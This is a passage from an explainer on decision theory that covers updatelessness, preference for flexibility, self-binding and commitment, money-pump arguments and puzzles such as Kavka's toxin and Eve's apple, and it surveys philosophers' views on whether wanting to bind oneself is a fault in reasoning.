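Macé and colleagues describe another kind of agent, which revises its policy only when doing so wouldn't leave it open to such exploitation. In the example, it would have to keep driving straight. If *c* should have been one half, driving straight is worth −5 by the revised prior, compared with −1 for swerving. They show that in general an agent can't guarantee both that it follows the best policy by its revised prior and that nobody can exploit its growing awareness. They prefer the agent that sometimes gets exploited, because they don't think avoiding exploitation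 justifies every loss.

The open-minded agent might still want to bind itself to a fixed policy, but Macé and colleagues suggest that it would need at least one of three reasons: rethinking takes too much computation, rethinking might lead it to beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse, or others respond differently to an agent that can rethink. For instance, an opponent may find a fixed policy easier to predict, which makes the policy a more effective threat.

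#### Choosing the prior again

An open-minded agent also needs a way to choose its revised prior. One suggestion, known as reverse Bayesianism, is to keep the ratios between the probabilities of the possibilities it already knew about. An agent that thought rain twice as likely as snow would still think so after first hearing of hail. Macé and colleagues cite the objection that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Hearing of hail may suggest the weather is colder than the agent thought, and so make snow more likely relative to rain.

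According to a comment on *In defense of open-minded UDT*, the original proposal also allowed an agent to revise its prior after reflecting on how priors should be set. This could correct some priors that are bad even though they leave nothing out. But it also gives the later self more freedom to depart from what the earlier self wanted, and an earlier self that distrusted such reflection might accept a loss to prevent it.

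A reader of the LessWrong version of *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that an agent can't expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction, since its prior should already account for any shift it expects. If Alice expected to become more worried about crazy drivers, she should be more worried now. The reply was that open-minded agents needn't violate a version of this principle adapted to growing awareness, and that the principle doesn't settle what Alice should do once the specific possibility has occurred to her. Before then, she could at most have set aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of", which wouldn't have helped her decide whether to swerve.

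### Keeping the menu open

A policy can prescribe responses only to observations the agent can describe in advance. An agent that expects surprises can prepare for them by leaving some choices to its later self. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied agents that choose a set of options now and pick one of them later. An agent has a preference for flexibility if it considers every set at least as good as any smaller set contained in it.

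Suppose a diner has to choose the menu for a dinner several months away. She thinks she is equally likely to want fish or steak.

| Menu | In the mood for fish | In the mood for steak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish only | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Steak only | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Fish and steak | 10 | 8 | 9 |

She would give up as much as 3 to have both dishes on the menu. If she already knew what she would want, the second dish would be worth nothing to her. Kreps showed that, under fairly weak conditions, an agent that values flexibility chooses as if it were uncertain about its future tastes. We can write the value of a menu *x* as

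V(x) = Σₛ max U(b, s), where the maximum is over all *b* in *x*.

Here *s* is a possible future taste, and U(b, s) is how good option *b* would be given that taste. The formula adds up the value of the best option for each taste. If the tastes are equally likely, dividing this sum by the number of tastes gives the averages in the table.

The diner could get the same 9 by committing herself to order fish or steak, whichever she is in the mood for. Leaving the choice open is more useful when she can't say what might change her mind. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, develop a later suggestion by Kreps that his model can describe such cases. The formula only requires an agent to think about how well different options might turn out for it, which it can do even if it can't list the events that might occur. Dekel, Lipman and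 Rustichini leave open whether the agent really foresees these possibilities or only acts as if it did.

In Kreps's original model, an agent's choices don't reveal which future tastes it has in mind. Dekel and colleagues give the example of an agent that always prefers a longer menu. Two lists of possible tastes with no taste in common would both explain its choices. Dekel and colleagues solve this problem by adding lotteries to the menus, such as an even chance of either of two dishes. If the agent's later choices maximise expected utility, its preferences among these menus reveal a unique set of possible future tastes.

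They also drop the assumption that extra options never do harm. An agent may worry about temptation, gain a strategic advantage from fewer options, or find a long menu too complicated. It may therefore want flexibility in some contingencies and commitment in others, and its choices among menus show where it wants each. Someone going to dinner might want to choose between fish and steak but also want the restaurant to keep the dessert trolley away.

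A preference for flexibility protects an agent only against changes it suspects might happen. Ahn and Sarver compare the tastes an agent seems to anticipate when choosing a menu with the tastes it shows when choosing from it, and work out when the agent has completely overlooked some of them. If it never occurred to the diner that she might want steak, she would value both "fish only" and "fish and steak" at 10. She would give up the steak option for a tiny discount, even though it is worth 3 to her on average.

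## Whether wanting to bind oneself is a fault in reasoning

Philosophers disagree about whether a commitment makes up for a lapse of reason or a lack of power. An agent that would give something up to bind itself expects its decision procedure to lead to bad results, which suggests that the procedure is defective. But wanting a tool often shows only that someone lacks a power, as when a person buys a ladder because she can't reach a high shelf.

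### Why not simply pay?

Yudkowsky, who co-developed functional decision theory, thinks that inconsistency over time is always a mistake, because an inconsistent agent that reflected on itself would want to change. Punishment is a familiar example. People would like to be committed to punishing anyone who hurts them, but once the harm is done they would rather save themselves the effort. Yudkowsky argues that an agent able to rewrite itself would remove that reluctance.

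The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a similar point about Parfit's hitchhiker, in a passage that DiGiovanni quotes in an essay critical of UDT. Carlsmith says that in the desert he would gladly rig a bomb to blow off his arm in town if he didn't pay the driver. He then asks why he shouldn't skip the bomb and "just, you know, pay in the city".

In counterfactual mugging, an agent that spends $44 to commit itself to paying the predictor ends up $44 worse off, however the coin lands, than an agent that would pay without a commitment. The first agent could also have paid without one.

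McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier based an account of rationality on this idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a rational agent deliberates in whatever way best serves its concerns. An agent that deliberates by always choosing the act that best serves its concerns sometimes does worse than one that keeps to a good plan.

In *Rationality and Success*, Greene (2013) quotes McClennen's wish for rationality to be "a positive capacity, not a liability". Greene argues that the troublesome cases all involve agents whom someone can reliably predict, and that these cases amount to Newcomb's problem with open boxes. He proposes that an agent should follow the plan that had the highest expected value at the beginning. He defends this by its results, because he thinks that once we allow for differences in how accurate people's beliefs are, we should be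 able to predict that rational people will do better than irrational ones.

Critics reply that irrationality is sometimes useful. In an example from Parfit, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill them all anyway, so he swallows a drug that makes him briefly insane. He reels about the room, telling the robber to go ahead because he loves his children. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best option is to flee before the police arrive. The man is wise to take the drug, even though it makes him act irrationally.

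Gauthier's supporters can answer that the man needed the drug only because he would otherwise have given in. If he could have ignored the threats with a clear head, and the robber had known this, he would have been just as safe. This is Carlsmith's question in another form. But in practice, a robber can see that a man has lost his wits more easily than he can see that the man has made a firm resolution.

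### Draining an agent of money

Another argument for calling inconsistency a defect is that a trader can exploit it. Take the present-biased person who gives half weight to anything later than today. She owns a voucher for $100 on day 10. On day 0, a trader offers, for a $5 fee, to replace it with a voucher for $150 on day 11. If she is naive, she accepts, because she values the new voucher at 75 and the old one at 50. On day 10, the trader offers to reverse the exchange for another $5. She now values the $100 at 100 and the $150 at 75, so she accepts again and ends up with her original voucher, having paid $10 in fees.

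A sophisticated chooser avoids this trap. On day 0 she foresees that she would reverse the exchange, so accepting the first offer is worth 0.5 × $95 − $5 = $42.50, compared with $50 for keeping her voucher. She declines and loses nothing. She would still pay up to $25 for an exchange that she couldn't reverse, so an agent can have a use for commitments without being exploitable in this way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Alex, who prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A, and reports that traders can exploit such preferences even when he knows which offers are coming. Suppose he owns A. The trader will first offer to leave him alone for $1. If he declines, she will offer to swap A for B and then leave. If he declines that too, she will offer to swap A for C. Working backwards, Alex sees that he would accept C at the last stage, so he would accept B at the second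 stage to avoid ending up with C. He therefore expects to end up with B unless he pays now, and he would rather have A and one dollar less. He pays $1 to keep a computer he could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

The CDT follower who paid $0.20 to avoid an offer of two boxes was in a similar position. But an agent that refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging breaks even, and the only complaint is that another policy had a better average payoff. The money-loss argument applies to that agent only if it pays for a commitment.

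Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, finds a more general weakness in these arguments. He considers an agent that always picks the option with the best worst case. It first chooses between 1 for certain and a gamble that pays 3 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't, then between 1 for certain and a gamble that pays 3 if it stays dry and nothing if it rains. It takes the certain option both times and gets 2, although the two gambles together would have paid 3 whatever the weather. This shows only that the rule does badly in one kind of situation. The rule may do very well in others, so we need a way to weigh its failures against its successes. Decision theories are meant to weigh results across uncertain situations, so Pettigrew proposes using each theory to evaluate itself.

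### Theories that recommend themselves

The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed this test in 1982, in a passage that Meacham quotes. Skyrms treated the choice of a decision theory as a decision problem. We can apply a theory to the question of which theory an agent should use for the series of problems the agent will face. A theory is self-recommending if it is among the best choices by its own standard.

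Pettigrew argues that a theory that fails this test can't be correct. Such a theory forbids its own use. If it were correct, it would forbid only what is irrational, so using it would be irrational. But it can't be irrational to use a theory that always gives the right answer, at least for an agent that has no trouble working the answer out.

Passing the test proves much less. A theory that permits everything passes, because it also permits itself. The rule of choosing the option with the best worst case passes trivially too. An agent following any theory might face a problem in which every option turns out as badly as possible, so all theories have the same worst case, and the rule permits them all, including itself.

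Expected utility theory passes in a more informative way if the agent's acts don't affect the probabilities of the states. In each problem the agent might face, the theory selects an option with the highest expected utility by the agent's own probabilities. No other rule can do better by those probabilities in any of the problems, so none can do better on average.

Many of the theory's rivals fail. One, from the philosopher Lara Buchak, gives extra weight to bad outcomes. In one version, an agent squares its chance of getting more than the minimum, so it values an even chance of 3 or nothing at 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 and prefers 1 for certain. Pettigrew calculated that if this agent doesn't know which of a wide range of problems it will face, it rates a less cautious version of the rule above its own. He also tested rules for agents with a range of probabilities, including the worst-case rule that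 caused trouble with the urn. Nearly all these rules imply that the agent would do better to act on the midpoint of the range.

Pettigrew leaves open whether CDT and EDT pass. Meacham excludes agents who expect to forget things, change their tastes or disobey the theory, because any theory might advise such agents not to rely on their later choices. Even with these exclusions, EDT fails the test before the agent sees the transparent boxes, and CDT fails it before the forecast in the original Newcomb's problem. These are the times when followers of each theory would pay to bind themselves.

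Defenders of CDT and EDT can question Pettigrew's claim that using a correct theory can't be irrational. In his model, a theory affects an agent's fortunes only through the options it selects. A predictor adds another route, because she fills the boxes according to what the agent would do. Following a theory could then leave the agent worse off even if each act it selected were rational at the time, just as staying sane would have left the man with the safe worse off. The two sides disagree about whether this is possible, so the test can't settle their dispute.

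### The toxin

Carlsmith's question assumes that a person can pay in town simply by resolving to. The philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a puzzle in 1983 to test whether resolutions work this way. A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money, but you may not hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for changing your mind.

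Most people would happily drink the toxin for $1 million, but the money is offered for intending at midnight to drink it, not for drinking it. By the afternoon, you either have the million or you don't, and drinking will only make you ill. If you realise this at midnight, you will expect not to drink, and it is hard to see how you could intend to do something you are confident you won't do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gauthier and McClennen think someone who did well to adopt a plan to drink is rationally required to carry it out. A person who reasons this way can expect to drink, so she can form the intention and collect the money. Others find it absurd that rationality could require her to make herself ill for nothing.

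The philosopher Michael Bratman also thinks that rational people should normally stick to their plans, but he thinks this depends partly on whether they would regret abandoning them in the end. Someone who keeps spending her retirement savings on small treats will regret it, so she has reason to stick to her plan to save. Regret gives less reason to drink the toxin, because a person who pours it away keeps her million and has little to regret.

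Collecting the money doesn't show that someone had a good reason to drink. A superstitious person might fear that taking the million without drinking the toxin would jinx her. She could easily form the intention to drink, and would get as much money as Gauthier's careful planner.

Bermúdez (2010) describes a general difficulty for resolute choice, which looks compelling when we survey the whole series of choices, although an agent has to act from a point within the series. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, gives more weight to past decisions, holding that a decision about the future binds by its rational authority, without triggering any mechanism that later forces the person to act. If he is right, a person can be bound by a decision and still be in control when the time comes. The toxin puzzle is a hard case for such authority, because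 the only reason to drink the toxin in the afternoon is that one decided to.

### Each self decides for itself

DiGiovanni rejects the idea that an earlier decision has this kind of authority, and draws on what the philosopher Brian Hedden calls time-slice rationality, which treats a person at different times as separate decision-makers. The traveller in the desert and the traveller in town have the same aims but different evidence, and neither has a privileged point of view. Each should do what is best given what she knows, and may need to coordinate with the other as she would with another person. If their choices together waste money, neither need have reasoned badly, because neither chose the whole sequence.

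The traveller in the desert may still bind her later self in town if she can. But DiGiovanni insists that an intention is not a commitment. Deciding in the desert to pay doesn't oblige her later self to pay, any more than endorsing a social norm obliges other people to follow it.

People carry out their intentions every day, but DiGiovanni answers that usually either nothing relevant has changed by the time they act, or the intention leads directly to the act, without a further decision. People also get their later selves to do unwelcome things by changing what those selves will prefer. Someone who has dragged herself to the gym may find it easier to exercise than to go home, and someone who has promised to keep a secret may feel guilty about telling it. But DiGiovanni finds it hard to imagine coming to feel worse about taking an extra $1,000 from an open box than about leaving it.

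To answer Carlsmith, DiGiovanni imagines that your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, finds you in town with the driver. The driver, who is too frail to harm anyone, demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to obey, since you are already safe, and on the time-slice view your later self is in the same position.

The comparison is less decisive if the driver rescued you because he predicted that your mother would burn the money. Her reliability would then have saved your life, and the dispute about what you should do in town becomes one about what she should do. The example still shows that sharing someone's aims doesn't by itself give a person a reason to carry out the policy that would have served those aims best.

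### Eve's apple

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003, final version 2004), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne use a story about Eve to argue that agents who cannot bind themselves are not at fault. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to her one by one, faster and faster, finishing within a fixed time. She may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled from the Garden of Eden.

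In Meacham's version, the first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, while expulsion is worth −10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking this one gives her more apple, and it can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite number. If she is sure that her present choice has no bearing on her later ones, she should take the piece under both CDT and EDT. She reasons the same way each time, so she takes every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She could have had nearly 1 by stopping after the first twenty pieces, so a commitment to stop there would be worth almost 10 to her.

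Eve's tastes haven't changed, she has forgotten nothing, and nobody has predicted her choices. If the series of choices were finite, we could work backwards from the last one, but here there is no last piece.

Arntzenius and colleagues accept that Eve is rationally required to get herself expelled. To make this easier to believe, they imagine infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece and concerned only for Eve's welfare. Adviser 37 knows he can't influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37. Every adviser gives good advice, and Eve is expelled. Arntzenius and colleagues see no need for further rules of rationality that apply only to whole sequences of decisions, since people face decisions one at a time.

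Resolving at the start to stop after a million pieces wouldn't help Eve, because she would have good reason to take the next one when it came. Even strong willpower might not be enough. If each later piece carried an independent one-in-ten-million chance of a lapse, she would be virtually certain to take infinitely many. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that people in situations like this suffer because they can't bind themselves, and that they may be perfectly rational.

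*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* uses Eve's predicament against money-loss arguments, pointing out that a trader could exploit agents like her although their preferences have no obvious defect. If neither binding nor a better account of deliberation can protect them, then being exploitable doesn't prove that an agent's preferences are irrational.

#### Meacham's objection

The rule behind this defence, which Meacham calls the Binding Principle, is that a theory isn't to blame for bad results that only agents who can't bind themselves suffer. He rejects it because the option of binding herself would give Eve a different problem, so the defence only shows that she would be fine in some other situation. Being omniscient would also help her, but we wouldn't excuse a theory for giving bad advice to everyone who isn't omniscient.

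Lacking the power to bind oneself would be a good excuse if no theory could do better without that power, but Meacham describes one that can. Under his cohesive decision theory, an agent should act as it would have bound itself to act, given its initial probabilities and aims. The theory closely resembles UDT and permits Eve to stop.

He also shows that the Binding Principle would favour one side in other debates. Suppose that the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win its bet. EDT favours the Red Sox either way, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. Over ten games, a follower of EDT can expect to lose $7, while a follower of CDT, who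 ignores the predictor and backs the Yankees, can expect to win $7.

Before the series, a follower of EDT would pay up to $14 to bind itself to back the Yankees, so under the Binding Principle its losses don't count against EDT. But the principle doesn't excuse CDT in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, because the agent could never have bound itself in time. The principle therefore strengthens the case for EDT, even though Arntzenius and his co-authors, who support CDT, used it to defend ordinary decision theory.

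Several people asked Meacham why an agent should act on its initial probabilities when it now has better ones. He replied that they were assuming the reasonable thing to do is to maximise expected utility using one's current probabilities, which cohesive decision theory denies. In his view, we should judge a theory by whether its advice seems right.

By that standard, Meacham's own theory also has a problem. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes there. The best complete policy is to go and stay sober, so under cohesive decision theory, she should go even though she believes she will probably drink. A sophisticated chooser would stay at home. Meacham acknowledges this result but still holds that the failures of ordinary decision theory count against it.

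### Treating UDT as a theory of commitment

One proposal for ending the dispute is to treat UDT as part of a separate subject, the theory of commitment, rather than as a rival to CDT and EDT. Decision theory would cover which act is rational, and the theory of commitment would cover what an agent should make its later selves do. The agent would commit as early as it can, making the kind of general commitment that turns a follower of CDT into Son of CDT. A follower of CDT can accept this and say that paying the predictor after heads is irrational, but that it was wise to become an agent that pays. DiGiovanni agrees that it might be reasonable to convince oneself of UDT in advance.

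If a follower of CDT and a follower of UDT have both bound themselves and both pay, they disagree only about whether to call the payment rational. Their disagreement has practical content if they would give the same person different advice at the same moment. In counterfactual mugging, the advice might be as follows:

| The agent's situation | Time-slice view | UDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast, with a free commitment on offer | Accept it | Accept it or not, but pay after heads |
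| Before the forecast, with a commitment on offer for $20 | Buy it if you would otherwise refuse to pay | Save the $20 and pay after heads |
| After heads, having made no commitment | Keep the $10 | Pay |

The disagreement in the second row is partly about what the agent will do. A supporter of UDT could agree that someone who is certain to refuse without the commitment should buy it. The disagreement in the third row is about how to act, and redefining "rational" doesn't remove it.

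The philosopher William MacAskill describes a case with higher stakes. You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but you can see a bomb inside that will kill you if you take that box. A predictor put the bomb there because she expected you to see it and take the right-hand box. If she had expected you to take the left-hand box, she would have put nothing in it. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion predictions.

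Before the forecast, a policy of taking the left-hand box carries a one in a trillion trillion risk of death, while taking the right-hand box almost certainly costs $100. People accept much greater risks to save less money, so the left-hand policy is better judged by the prior probabilities. UDT therefore recommends taking the left-hand box even though you can see the bomb. The commitment theorist gives the same advice to someone who bound herself earlier, and can add that a sensible gamble has led her to do something terrible. But if you had never made a commitment, a commitment theorist who otherwise follows CDT or EDT would tell you to pay the $100 and live.

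The proposal also depends on people being able to make the general commitment. If DiGiovanni is right about intentions, many people who think they have made it have only resolved to act in a certain way, and a good predictor would know that they might still back out. They could then pay predictors without having gained anything from being predictable. DiGiovanni also points out that some arguments for UDT concern situations with no earlier self to make a commitment. For instance, no one existed before learning that she existed, so no earlier self could have wanted to bind her on that point.
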